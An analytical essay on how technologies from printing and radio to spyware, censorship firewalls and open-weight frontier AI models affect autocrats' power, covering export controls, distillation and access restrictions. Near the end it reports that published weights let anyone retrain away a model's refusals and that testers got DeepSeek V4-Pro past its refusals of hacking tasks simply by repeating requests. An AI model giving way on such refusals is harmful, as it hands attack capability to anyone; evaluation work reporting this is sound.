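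Sheffey and colleagues extracted 6.9 million website names from the leak and tested which were blocked in China, Pakistan, Myanmar and Algeria. Nearly 299,000 of the blocked sites were missing from the two lists that censorship researchers normally test, so researchers had been overlooking a great deal of censorship, some of it aimed at VPN services.

However, the leaked names are not a list of what Geedge's customers block. Many seem to come from recordings of ordinary traffic, and the files contain few of the customers' actual blocklists. In Pakistan, 1.6% of the leaked names were blocked, compared with 1.9% of the world's million most popular sites. In China, 3.2% of the leaked names were blocked, compared with 0.8% of the popular sites.

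The leak is more informative about how Geedge works. One document describes a filter on a mobile network in Quanzhou, in south-eastern China, that intercepted downloads of Android apps. Sheffey and colleagues think Geedge may have used these apps to work out how to block VPNs. Geedge also kept detailed lists of servers belonging to NordVPN, a popular service. A small country's censors could hardly do such research alone, but a vendor can do it once and sell the result to every client.

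Dawn's *Pakistani authorities allegedly spying on millions through mass surveillance systems* reports that Pakistan's telecoms companies used the firewall to block the websites of the opposition party PTI, its candidates, and the investigative news outlet Fact Focus. During the February 2024 election, PTI's founder, Imran Khan, was in prison, and the government suspended mobile service on polling day. PTI-backed candidates still won more seats than any other group, but the party's rivals formed the government. Censorship apparently did little to change how people voted, and PTI lacked the allies to take power.

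### Spyware

Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, is the best-known commercial spyware. In the most advanced attacks, the operator sends a file that the target's phone processes automatically. The file exploits a flaw in the phone's software to install Pegasus, which can then read messages, copy photos and switch on the microphone. The owner doesn't have to click on anything and may never notice.

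A price list for Pegasus that *The New York Times* published in 2016 showed a set-up fee of $500,000 and another $650,000 to hack ten iPhones, so the first ten targets cost $115,000 each. Spyware therefore suits a ruler who already knows which opponents he wants to monitor.

NSO says it sells only to vetted governments, for use against criminals and terrorists. In 2016 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found an attempt to put NSO's Pegasus spyware on the phone of Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights campaigner in the United Arab Emirates, who was arrested the next year. In 2021 a group of news organisations obtained about 50,000 phone numbers that they believed NSO's customers had picked as possible targets. Amnesty's technicians examined 67 of the phones and found traces of Pegasus, or of attempts to install it, on 37. NSO denied that the numbers were a list of its customers'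 targets.

Elected governments also used imported spyware. In Poland, someone repeatedly hacked Krzysztof Brejza's phone while he was running the main opposition campaign in the 2019 election, which his side lost. After the opposition won in 2023, the new authorities disclosed that Polish agencies had used Pegasus against 578 people.

These investigations show whom governments targeted, but not how much difference the spyware made. There seems to be no spyware equivalent of the Huawei study, and one would be very difficult to do because buyers and sellers are secretive. Mansoor's government had detained him before Pegasus existed, so it did not need spyware to decide he was a threat.

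### What did export rules, blacklists and lawsuits achieve?

In 2013 the roughly forty members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control pact, agreed to restrict sales of the tools that deliver spyware and of some equipment for monitoring internet traffic. China and Israel are not members, though Israel largely follows the pact's lists of controlled goods. Each member decides which sales to license, and some companies have allegedly ignored the rules. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of FinFisher, a spyware company that was by then insolvent, with selling to Turkey without a licence.

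American blacklisting hurt NSO more. In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List, so American companies needed a licence to supply it with technology. That same month Israel reportedly cut the list of countries where its companies could sell such tools from 102 to 37, dropping Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. L3Harris, an American defence company, abandoned a plan to buy NSO's technology in 2022 after the White House objected. But NSO survived, and in October 2025 it confirmed that American investors had bought a controlling stake.

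Intellexa, a group of spyware companies run by former Israeli intelligence officer Tal Dilian, proved harder to stop. Its product, Predator, turned up on a Greek journalist's phone in 2022, and someone had tried to install it on an opposition leader's phone. The United States blacklisted Intellexa in 2023 and imposed financial sanctions on Dilian in March 2024. Security researchers saw much of Predator's server network disappear and then return within months. In December 2025 the Trump administration lifted sanctions on three people connected with Intellexa. Two months later an Athens court convicted Dilian and three others over the Greek affair, but they remained free while they appealed.

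The clearest success was against Sandvine, which the United States blacklisted in February 2024 for helping Egypt's government censor the internet and spy on its critics. Sandvine promised to leave 56 countries that it did not consider democratic, and came off the list that October. Its withdrawal did not necessarily leave censors without equipment. In Pakistan, Geedge had already replaced Sandvine's system in 2023.

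Blacklists have hurt Chinese companies less, which have a huge market at home. In 2019 the United States blacklisted the camera maker Hikvision and several facial-recognition firms for their part in the repression in Xinjiang. Hikvision's annual revenue still rose from about 58 billion yuan that year to about 92 billion in 2024. Foreign pressure may have led Hikvision to end its contracts with five local governments in Xinjiang, but by then their surveillance systems had been running for years.

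The United States has also bought spyware. In 2023 President Biden barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that threatened national security or that foreign governments had used to abuse human rights. In 2025 the immigration agency ICE revived a contract with Paragon, a spyware company founded in Israel, a few months after Italy's government admitted using Paragon's product on activists who rescue migrants at sea.

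WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019 for using its servers to attack about 1,400 phones. In May 2025 a California jury ordered NSO to pay about $168 million. The judge later cut the punitive damages to about $4 million but also banned NSO from targeting WhatsApp again, a ban NSO had warned could put it out of business. NSO appealed.

Governments that buy spyware have usually escaped liability in court, because states are immune from most lawsuits abroad. But in January 2026, London's High Court ordered Saudi Arabia to pay more than £3 million to Ghanem al-Masarir, a Saudi satirist living in Britain whose phones had been infected with Pegasus in 2018. Saudi Arabia had stopped taking part in the case, so he may never receive the money.

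## Which conditions decided whether diffusion checked or strengthened autocrats?

Printing hurt popes more than kings, and German radio hurt the Nazis until they controlled it. The table compares the six cases on five conditions that might explain such differences, and the last column gives a rough result for each case.

| Technology | Who could use it without permission | Chokepoint | Data that mainly a state could use | Ruler's answer | Politics when it arrived | Rough result |
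|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing | Anyone with capital, until rulers licensed printers | Few at first, later the licensed guilds | Almost none | Licences: cheap inside one kingdom, weak across borders | Rival states, and a Church that many princes resented | Popes lost much of northern Europe; kings survived |
| Telegraph and radio | Radio listeners, but hardly any senders | Telegraph offices and transmitters | Copies of telegrams; nothing from radio | Taking over the stations: very cheap | A sultan with disloyal officers; a failing German democracy | Usually helped whoever held the network |
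| Internet and mobile phones | Almost anyone with a connection | Internet providers and phone companies | A great deal, including locations and contacts | Filters, paid commenters, shutdowns: fairly cheap | Mostly settled autocracies | More protest, few falls |
| Public-key encryption | Anyone with the software | None in the mathematics; app stores and phones in practice | Call records | Blocking apps, seizing phones, spyware: often costly per person | Democracies with strong courts and software firms | Ended cheap mass reading, at least for a time |
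| Satellite imagery | Anyone who could pay | Satellite companies and the governments that license them | Little about a ruler's own citizens | Denial: cheap | Rulers at war or firmly in power | Exposure, rarely restraint |
| Surveillance systems | Few people outside government | Vendors and export licences | Nearly all of it | None needed, since the ruler was the customer | Autocracies and weak democracies, often with unrest | Less unrest in China, unclear elsewhere |

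### What Orwell's rule leaves out

The table omits price, although Orwell's rule depends on it. The rule explains encryption well. PGP was free, anyone could copy it, and American export controls failed to keep it in the United States, so Orwell would probably have grouped it with the rifle.

Radio receivers are harder to fit to the rule. Radio had switched from hurting the Nazi vote to helping it by March 1933, five months before the Nazis showed off their People's Receiver, so falling prices can't explain the change. That is true even if, as one could object, receivers were never cheap enough to test the rule. The least expensive version of the People's Receiver still cost 76 Reichsmarks, a considerable sum for poorer households, according to German History Intersections' *Radio*.

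Cameras don't fit either. A shopkeeper can buy the same camera as the police, but has no national collection of identity photographs to match faces against. In the Chinese study, cameras without facial recognition had no measurable effect on unrest.

So the price that matters is that of the part that produces the political effect, which may not be the part people buy. For radio this was the transmitter, and for cameras it is the software plus the identity records. Encryption comes closer to Orwell's rifle because the software produces most of the effect by itself. The cost of the ruler's countermeasures matters too, as Orwell partly acknowledged when he limited his rule to weapons that could not be countered.

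The rule is doubtful even for guns. *Guns and Books* (2009), by Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, argues that the Ottoman sultans welcomed firearms because they brought in more revenue and made revolt less attractive. Soldiers collected many of the taxes. The Janissaries, the sultan's standing infantry, began using firearms within a few decades of the 1380s, and most of them carried guns by the mid-sixteenth century. Orwell could reply that he dated the musket's democratic age from the flintlock, a later and better design. Still, the Ottoman example suggests a cheap weapon can favour the side that organises its use first.

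### Testing the other conditions

The best evidence for any condition in the table concerns the chokepoint, in this case the radio transmitters. When Hitler's government took over German radio in January 1933, the masts, the sets and nearly all the listeners stayed the same, but radio's effect on the Nazi vote reversed within five weeks. Adena and colleagues found that while the Weimar government held the transmitters, radio reduced support for the right-wing referendum of 1929 and raised President Hindenburg's vote in 1932. Radio had no effect on Nazi party membership until Hitler controlled the broadcasts.

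But Abdülhamid owned almost the whole Ottoman telegraph network in 1908, and his clerks used it to demand a constitution. A ruler controls a chokepoint only while the people who work there obey him. The chokepoint can also be abroad, as it was for Italians listening to the BBC, or a government can promise not to use one it controls, as Malaysia's did to attract investors.

Freedom to use a technology without permission has a weaker record of checking autocrats, and seems to have been neither sufficient nor strictly necessary. Anyone with enough money could buy pictures of Darfur, but villages there kept burning. The rebels of 1908 succeeded using a network on which every message had to go through a state employee.

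On data, Dragu and Lupu suggest that rulers gain most from networks that are centralised and easy to search. A secret police force could tap any landline but could not listen to everyone. Radio and television are easy to control, but a ruler who censors them tightly learns little about what the audience thinks. On the internet, a ruler can let people complain, search the complaints, and delete only those that might draw a crowd.

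East Germany and Ukraine are counter-examples. The Stasi kept files on millions of people, yet on 9 October 1989 the police let some 70,000 people march through Leipzig. In Kyiv in 2014 the authorities could tell which phones were near the protests, and Yanukovych still lost power. Both governments could identify many of their opponents, but their forces stood aside at the decisive moment.

Countermeasures that are easy to carry out can also fail. With an internet shutdown, the bigger danger to the government is how people react. Egypt's government needed little more than orders to internet providers to cut the country off in 2011, but the crowds in Cairo grew.

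### Was it rivalry that let printing spread in Europe?

Coşgel and colleagues argue that competition between European states made printing hard to suppress, because a printer could move to a rival's territory. The scribes' guild of Paris delayed the press there by only about 20 years. No comparable group of rival states surrounded the sultan's Turkish-speaking subjects.

Comparing Europe with the Ottoman Empire cannot show how much rivalry contributed, because the two also differed in literacy, wages and religion. Ottoman readers could get some printed books from abroad. Presses in Italy and Paris could print in Arabic script long before the eighteenth century, and in 1588 the sultan protected merchants who imported such books, but there is little sign that Ottoman readers bought many. Coşgel and colleagues cite estimates that only 2–3% of Ottoman subjects could read around 1800, compared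 with 10–30% of people in sixteenth-century Western Europe, though they add that Europe's head start in printing may partly explain the gap. Wages were also lower in Istanbul than in north-western Europe. Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution* treats Müteferrika's press as a product of chance in an environment that was not ready for it.

England and France are also counter-examples within Europe, since they had rivals on every side and still brought most of their printers under control. *Political Legitimacy and Technology Adoption* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2011) summarises an argument by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson that elites tend to accept new technology if they face strong competition or if nobody can threaten them. Those in between, who are fairly strong but fear replacement, block it the most. If this is right, a little rivalry could make a ruler more hostile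 to a new technology than no rivalry at all.

### When would a ruler let a technology in?

Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin base their argument about sultans and religious scholars on a general model, in which a ruler admits a technology if the extra output outweighs any loss of support from those who persuade people to obey him. He can also allow some uses and ban others.

The sultan in the earlier example loses by allowing unrestricted printing, because it raises output from 100 to 110 but cuts his share from 20% to 15%, leaving him 16.5 instead of 20. If he allows only secular books, output might rise to 105 while the scholars keep their authority and his share stays at 20%, which would give him 21. Ahmed III adopted roughly this policy in 1727.

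If local notables began collecting taxes for him, and people obeyed them for reasons unrelated to religion, religious books might reduce his share only to 19.5%. He would then receive 21.45 and should allow everything. The Ottoman Empire changed in this way, according to Coşgel and colleagues. Notables grew more important during the seventeenth century, while corruption and family privilege damaged the scholars' reputation. Half of the 58 chief jurists appointed between 1708 and 1839 came from 11 families. The government lifted its restriction on printing religious books in 1802.

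The model can also include the cost of enforcement. If smuggling is easy, keeping religious books out might cost the ruler 5. He would receive 21 − 5 = 16 from the restriction, less than the 16.5 he would get by giving it up. Rivalry between states can therefore open a country to printing against its ruler's wishes. Coşgel and colleagues add that banning Arabic type was cheaper to enforce than banning particular titles, presumably because an inspector could recognise the script at a glance.

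The 2011 paper applies a version with two supporting groups to Russia. Tsar Nicholas I (ruled 1825–1855) refused most requests for industrial loans, and his finance minister complained that railways increased social equality. Nicholas relied on landed nobles to police the peasants and collect taxes, and on a bureaucracy that nobles also dominated. In one sample, half the top officials owned at least 20 serfs. Industry threatened both groups, and neither could take the other's place. After Russia's defeat in the Crimean War, landowners gradually lost their hold on the bureaucracy, and the government accepted industrialisation late in the century.

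These histories fit the model, but a historian could probably make most histories fit it. Nobody measured how much printing would have hurt the scholars, so the main evidence of the harm is that the sultans restricted printing. Even that restriction is partly inferred. The 2011 paper concedes that the supposed ban of 1485 may not be authentic, but takes the absence of printed books as evidence that some ban existed. Low demand would also explain their absence, and Schwartz found no ban in the surviving documents. The model is more useful for asking who persuades people to obey any given autocrat, and whether a particular technology would weaken those persuaders.

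### Why an early strike matters

In the full version of Dragu and Lupu's model, the ruler decides how much effort to put into stopping opponents before they organise, for example by monitoring or arresting them. The opposition decides how much effort to put into organising. Neither side knows the other's choice, and better technology makes both prevention and organising easier.

A ruler who expects a determined opposition puts more into prevention because he has more to lose, but an opposition that expects heavy prevention does less because the police will probably break it up before it can march. A technology that helps both sides therefore gives the ruler two reasons to do more, since prevention becomes easier and his opponents become more dangerous. Its effect on the opposition is mixed, because the technology helps it act but also leads it to expect heavier prevention.

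The table shows the results of the simplest version of the model. The technology levels are in arbitrary units, and the percentages are not estimates for any real country.

| Level of technology | Chance that the ruler stops the opposition from organising | Chance that an organised opposition wins | Chance that the government falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 24% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 40% | 32% |
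| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% | 8% |

As technology improves, the government at first becomes more likely to fall. The risk peaks at a technology level of about 0.58 and then declines. An opposition that manages to organise is equally likely to win at levels 0.5 and 2, but the government is four times as likely to fall at 0.5 because at level 2 it usually catches the organisers in time.

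In a version of the model where the technology helps only the opposition, raising its level from 1 to 4 increases an organised opposition's chance of winning from 50% to 80%. The ruler responds with more prevention, which raises his chance of stopping the opposition from organising from 50% to 80%. The chance that the government falls drops from 25% to 16%, so such a technology would keep the ruler in power longer. He is still worse off, because the burden of the extra prevention outweighs the added safety.

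Dragu and Lupu's model leaves out backlash. In the model, more repression always discourages the opposition, but in Kyiv police violence brought more people into the square. The ruler's agents in the model may be expensive, but they never change sides. Nobody can measure a country's level of technology on the model's scale, so nobody can tell whether the country has passed the peak. A supporter of the model can therefore place Africa before the peak if phones increase protest there, and place other countries after it if digital repression reduces protest in them.

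### What rulers learn

The head start that activists often have over officials doesn't last. Dragu and Lupu note that governments increased their capacity for prevention after the uprisings in Egypt and Turkey. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI and censorship, cites Freedom House's finding that global internet freedom has declined for 15 straight years. The decline therefore began around the time of the Arab Spring.

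Freedom House's index scores such things as blocked websites and arrests for online posts, so it measures how hard governments are trying to control the internet, but not whether this keeps them in power. The scores of half the countries it had ranked as free also fell, so elected governments were learning these methods as well. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) likewise describes digital authoritarian practices spreading in the United States and Western Europe.

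Rulers may now be learning faster how to control new technology. Catholic authorities took 27 years after Luther published his theses to issue a formal index of banned books. Russia failed to block Telegram in 2018 but was blocking WhatsApp by early 2026. A government that hires Geedge can avoid many of the mistakes because the company has already worked on internet censorship in China. This comparison is crude, though, because it depends on which events one chooses.

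Rulers also learn to use technologies they once feared. In 1831 the Ottoman government opened a printing house for its first official newspaper, and later used it to print school books and administrative publications. Louis XIII's *Gazette* was an earlier example, and the Chinese government's use of the internet is a later one.

But opponents learn too, and a new technology can make a ruler's experience less useful. Iran's government had become good at shutting down the internet, but in January 2026 people still sent videos out of the country through Starlink dishes.

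### How far can six cases support a rule?

If each of the five conditions could only be present or absent, they could combine in 32 ways. Six cases can cover at most six of these combinations, so comparing the rows of the table can't isolate each condition's effect. Some conditions also tend to occur together. Phones and the internet both have a central network and huge amounts of user data, so we can't tell from them which condition helps rulers more.

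Hindsight is another problem. Anyone who fills in such a table already knows the outcomes, and a condition that people can judge only after the outcome is not much use for prediction. In 2020, when Russia's regulator gave up on blocking Telegram, a fair-minded observer would probably have written that autocrats had no easy way to counter popular messaging apps. Six years later the same observer would have to change the entry.

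The cases are also famous ones, and less famous technologies might support different conclusions. In the late 1970s, supporters of Ayatollah Khomeini copied his sermons onto cassette tapes and passed them around Iran. The tapes had no chokepoint and gave the shah's police no searchable data, so the table's conditions would predict trouble for the shah, who fell in 1979. His successors founded another autocracy. Romania, by contrast, made people register their typewriters with the police from 1983, and the police kept a sample of each machine's print. Even with this nearly complete control of a technology, the government fell in 1989.

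Six cases can disprove a universal rule, because one clear counterexample is enough, but they can't show how often a weaker rule holds. Comparisons within a case are more useful for that than comparisons between cases, so the reversal of German radio deserves more weight than the contrast between Europe and the Ottoman Empire.

The counter-examples suggest that the outcome also depends on whether the people who run the network and carry the guns obey orders, a condition missing from the table. The Iranian army declared itself neutral in 1979, and Romania's changed sides in 1989. Obedience probably explains more of these outcomes than any feature of the technology. But it is very hard to measure in advance, because soldiers who intend to refuse an order have strong reason to hide their intention until the order comes.

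## How is frontier AI spreading, and who controls its parts?

Who could use German radio for politics depended on one part, the transmitter. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, has several such parts, and some are much easier to copy than others.

Most frontier models are language models, which answer questions, write software and can increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer without help. A model's weights are the numbers, sometimes more than a trillion, that its developer adjusts during training, and they hold nearly everything the model has learned. Running the model takes compute, meaning chips and the data centres that house them. People without enough chips can buy cloud access, which lets them use a model or rent chips in another company's data centres. Adapting a model to a particular job, such as answering tax questions in Amharic,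 also takes data (examples of good answers) and people who can train it further.

| Part | Can others copy it? | Who can withhold it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, in hours, once someone publishes them | The developer before publication, nobody afterwards |
| Compute | No | Chip makers, and governments that license exports |
| Cloud access | No, though customers can copy the answers | The provider or its government, at any moment |
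| Data | Public text easily, private records only with access | Whoever holds the records |
| Skill | Slowly, by training people | Employers, to a limited degree |

*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) summarises why many people wanted to govern AI through compute. Chips are physical objects, few companies can make the best ones, and training a frontier model takes data centres too large to hide. Kembery predicted that smaller, cheaper and openly published models would undermine this approach. Both arguments have held up so far, as only a few companies can train a frontier model, but some of them publish theirs for anyone to download.

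### From Llama to Kimi K3

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month, and Chinese companies rushed to build something similar. According to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, many of them began with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, published by the American company Meta. Meta's models were therefore helping Chinese developers while American chip controls were meant to slow them down.

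Chinese companies soon published strong models of their own. In January 2025 DeepSeek surprised much of the industry with R1, an open-weight model that reasons at length before it answers. That November Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged it the best Chinese model at that point, though behind the leading American ones. In June 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which CAISI thought was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at the time.

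Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its 2.8 trillion weights on 27 July. Moonshot called it the first open model of about that size (Lv 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). On the testing site Arena, K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at coding the visible parts of websites. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios 2026) treated this as the end of an American lead that officials had put at six to 12 months.

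### How far behind are open models?

K3 did less well on other tests. Arena's rankings come from users who compare two answers and vote for one, so a model can do well there without being able to do the hardest work. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI tested K3's hacking ability before the weights came out and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, K3 had to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's software into working attacks. It never gained full control of the program, whereas the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But it finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, which only a few closed models had done before.

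Epoch AI, a research group, has the most systematic estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones. It combines many tests into one score and measures the age of the closed model that the best open model has just matched. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6, above OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). The scores are uncertain by several points, so K2.6 may be as good as Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch's main method counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed model is clearly better, and puts the average gap in early 2026 at four months. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the gap is six months.

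Both figures may be too low. Epoch says open models tend to do worse on private tests, where developers can't practise on the questions, and closed laboratories don't release all their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. DeepSeek had estimated three to six months.

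Researchers have tracked the gap between open and closed models most closely in hacking, because a published model could give anyone that ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI warned that open models might not repeat the jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had made in April 2026. By August Z.ai had GLM-5.3, which succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests on the Chrome flaws, against 56 for Mythos Preview. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports this result and CAISI's broader estimate that GLM-5.3 is about four months behind the American frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it six to seven months behind.

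The lag is probably about half a year, perhaps more on tasks that developers can't practise for. A six-month delay matters a great deal to a government trying to fix its software before attackers get the same tools, but much less to someone who wants a model to sort and summarise documents, which last winter's best model could already do well.

### What does it take to run one?

K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes in their compact form, according to Thunder Compute, a company that rents out chips. They fit on one ordinary hard drive and would take about three and a half hours to download at one gigabit per second.

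Running the model is harder, because the weights have to fit in the chips' own fast memory. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, has 80 gigabytes, so K3 needs at least 20 of them (1,560 / 80 = 19.5). These chips usually come eight to a server, so K3 needs three servers, which would have cost several hundred thousand dollars at 2024 prices. K3 uses only 16 of its 896 blocks of "experts" for each piece of text, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. That reduces calculation but doesn't save much memory, because the next piece of text may need different blocks.

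A ministry or a medium-sized company could afford this hardware, but most opposition groups could not. These groups could instead pay a hosting company to run the model, which might not cost much. Each attempt at AISI's simulated network attack used up to 100 million tokens (fragments of words), which cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But a hosting company can see its customers' questions or cut off their access. Losing one host matters less with an open model, because any other company with enough chips can offer it.

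Smaller models need much less hardware. Epoch reported in August 2025 that models which fit on a single consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. If that still holds, an activist with a good gaming computer can privately run something close to last year's best model. But Epoch's comparison relied on standard tests, and if small open models do better on public tests than on private ones, the real lag is longer than Epoch found.

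### Distillation

Companies that keep their weights secret still sell their models' answers, and a competitor can use those answers to train its own model, a method called distillation. The competitor sends the stronger model many questions, such as programming problems, and records the answers along with any steps it can see. It then trains its own model to produce similar answers. The copy is imperfect because the competitor never sees the stronger model's weights, but distillation is much cheaper than paying experts to write the answers.

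Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is over distilling someone else's model against the owner's terms. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in China, so a Chinese laboratory that wants their answers has to disguise itself or go through an intermediary. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Just Security. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which someone asking 20 questions a day would reach in about a month, so any one account could look like an ordinary customer.

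On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory about DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. It accused the six companies of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of exchanges since late 2024, according to MeriTalk. The advisory also listed which models each company had targeted and how the companies disguised their requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the extraction, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

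China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports its argument that distillation is a normal and neutral technique, that American companies use it too, and that some have disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used the accusations as a pretext to act against Chinese firms. Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026) reports that Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, said she had not read the reports and credited China's progress to self-reliance. The commerce ministry seems to defend distillation more than deny that it happened, and it doesn't address the fraudulent accounts. But much of the evidence presumably comes from American companies that compete with the accused.

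It is harder to judge how much distillation contributed. The advisory, as quoted by CyberScoop, calls it "the core" of the firms' development strategy, not just a supplement. A few billion tokens is a tiny share of the ten trillion or more that a large model typically processes in its first stage of training. But it could be a large share of the later stage, in which the model learns to reason and use tools, and outsiders don't know how the six firms trained their models. K3's win over Fable 5 on one test suggests that Moonshot didn't rely on copying alone, since Fable 5 had come out only five weeks earlier and Moonshot could hardly have learned much from it.

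The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, predicted in April that laboratories that depend on distillation would struggle as American companies got better at detecting it, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). As a rough test, if the agencies are right about "the core", the gap should widen once the companies block most of the fake accounts. If it doesn't, Chinese developers were probably doing most of the work themselves.

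### Can a free model make a country dependent?

Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, argues that a country which adopts free Chinese models can still become dependent on China. Free weights make a Chinese model the obvious first choice. The government then has to pay for chips and cloud services to run the model, and its engineers adapt it, build software around it and train their colleagues to use it. Each step makes switching more expensive. AI also improves so fast that the country will want the next version, which only the supplier has.

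Sharma's precedent is Ethiopia's telephone network. In 2006 the Chinese company ZTE offered Ethiopia's authoritarian government $1.5 billion in Chinese state credit to build a national network, without asking it to open its economy. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But officials awarded huge contracts without competition, and repayment stretched over a decade. ZTE gained so much leverage that Ethiopia split the next contract between it and Huawei, another Chinese supplier, and only then, years later, recovered some of its bargaining power. Rich countries have also found such equipment expensive to remove. The approved cost of taking Chinese gear out of rural American networks has reached $4.98 billion, and the work is unfinished after six years.

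Some suppliers are trying to tie their models to other products. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model with a number format that it said was designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. Eight Chinese chip makers had DeepSeek's latest model running on the day it came out. Alibaba uses its free Qwen models to bring customers to its cloud business. Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. American firms do similar things, as Sharma acknowledges, and Meta's licence also has a commercial restriction. She thinks the difference is that the Chinese state backs the chips and data centres that Chinese models are tied to.

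Malaysia's experience in 2025 fits the argument less well. The government announced a "sovereign" AI system, which turned out to be DeepSeek's model running on Huawei's chips, and withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. The system depended on Chinese suppliers for both the model and the hardware, but the United States was the country that used leverage over Malaysia.

The main counter-argument is that nobody can take back a downloaded file. A phone network needs spare parts and software updates from its supplier, and Huawei can refuse to send them. A country that has K3's weights can copy them and run them on any suitable chips for as long as it likes. AISI lists this reliability among the benefits of open models, since the provider can't change or withdraw them. Sharma concedes the point, and adds that moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days rather than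 years and that South-East Asia's main regional models deliberately mix American and Chinese foundations.

On present evidence, then, the dependence is weak, and Sharma's argument is mostly a forecast. A government that has downloaded a model can keep using it without the developer's help. A model that sorts intercepted messages works just as well after better ones appear, but one that looks for flaws in software loses much of its value once an adversary has a stronger one. The cost of chips may turn out to be a more lasting constraint, because a government that has filled a data centre with one company's chips can't switch to another's without buying new hardware.

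The same permanence worries security officials. A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, ban users and fix weaknesses. It loses these controls when it publishes the weights, and anyone can then retrain the model to remove its refusals. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes declined AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got it to agree by repeating the request, without retraining it.

### What can governments and companies still withhold?

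The United States has mainly tried to withhold chips. Besides the 2022 controls on China, the Biden administration issued a rule in January 2025 that would have capped how much AI compute most countries could buy. The Trump administration rescinded it in May, just before most of it would have taken effect. The controls on China seem to have had some effect. Epoch estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took about a tenth as much compute to train as GPT-5, though Epoch's figure for GPT-5 is speculative. But Kimi K2.5 also shows how much a laboratory can do with less compute. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, notes in *Two Loops* (2026) that the controls mainly target training. Open models reduce the compute companies need to use AI, for example in factories, where they can collect data that improves the next model.

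The US government has found it harder to decide what to do about Chinese models that anyone can download. In December 2025 Congress ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems. After K3 came out, the Trump administration reportedly considered making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models and putting Moonshot on the Entity List, the blacklist that the Biden administration had used against NSO. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions. Sharma doubts that a ban on downloading would be lawful, a question similar to the 1990s case over whether encryption code was protected speech. The White House's testing framework of August 2026 covers closed models that companies submit voluntarily and expressly doesn't restrict open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework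 means for China* (2026).

Closed models are much easier to withhold. In April 2026 Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and offered it to selected institutions so they could find weaknesses in their own software. Institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, eventually got access. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop serving Mythos and its public model Fable 5 to foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. By early July the government had lifted the controls on Fable after new safeguards, but only some "trusted" American organisations could use Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026).

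The order gave other countries a reason to want models that nobody could switch off. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, reports that Z.ai's shares rose by more than 30% on the next trading day, after the company had released GLM-5.2 with a pointed remark about rules that can withdraw a model at any moment. Chinese models were already popular for their price. DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for V4 Pro, compared with $50 for Anthropic's Fable 5. An analyst Gordon quotes also expected ambitious countries, for instance in the Middle East, to build their own models.

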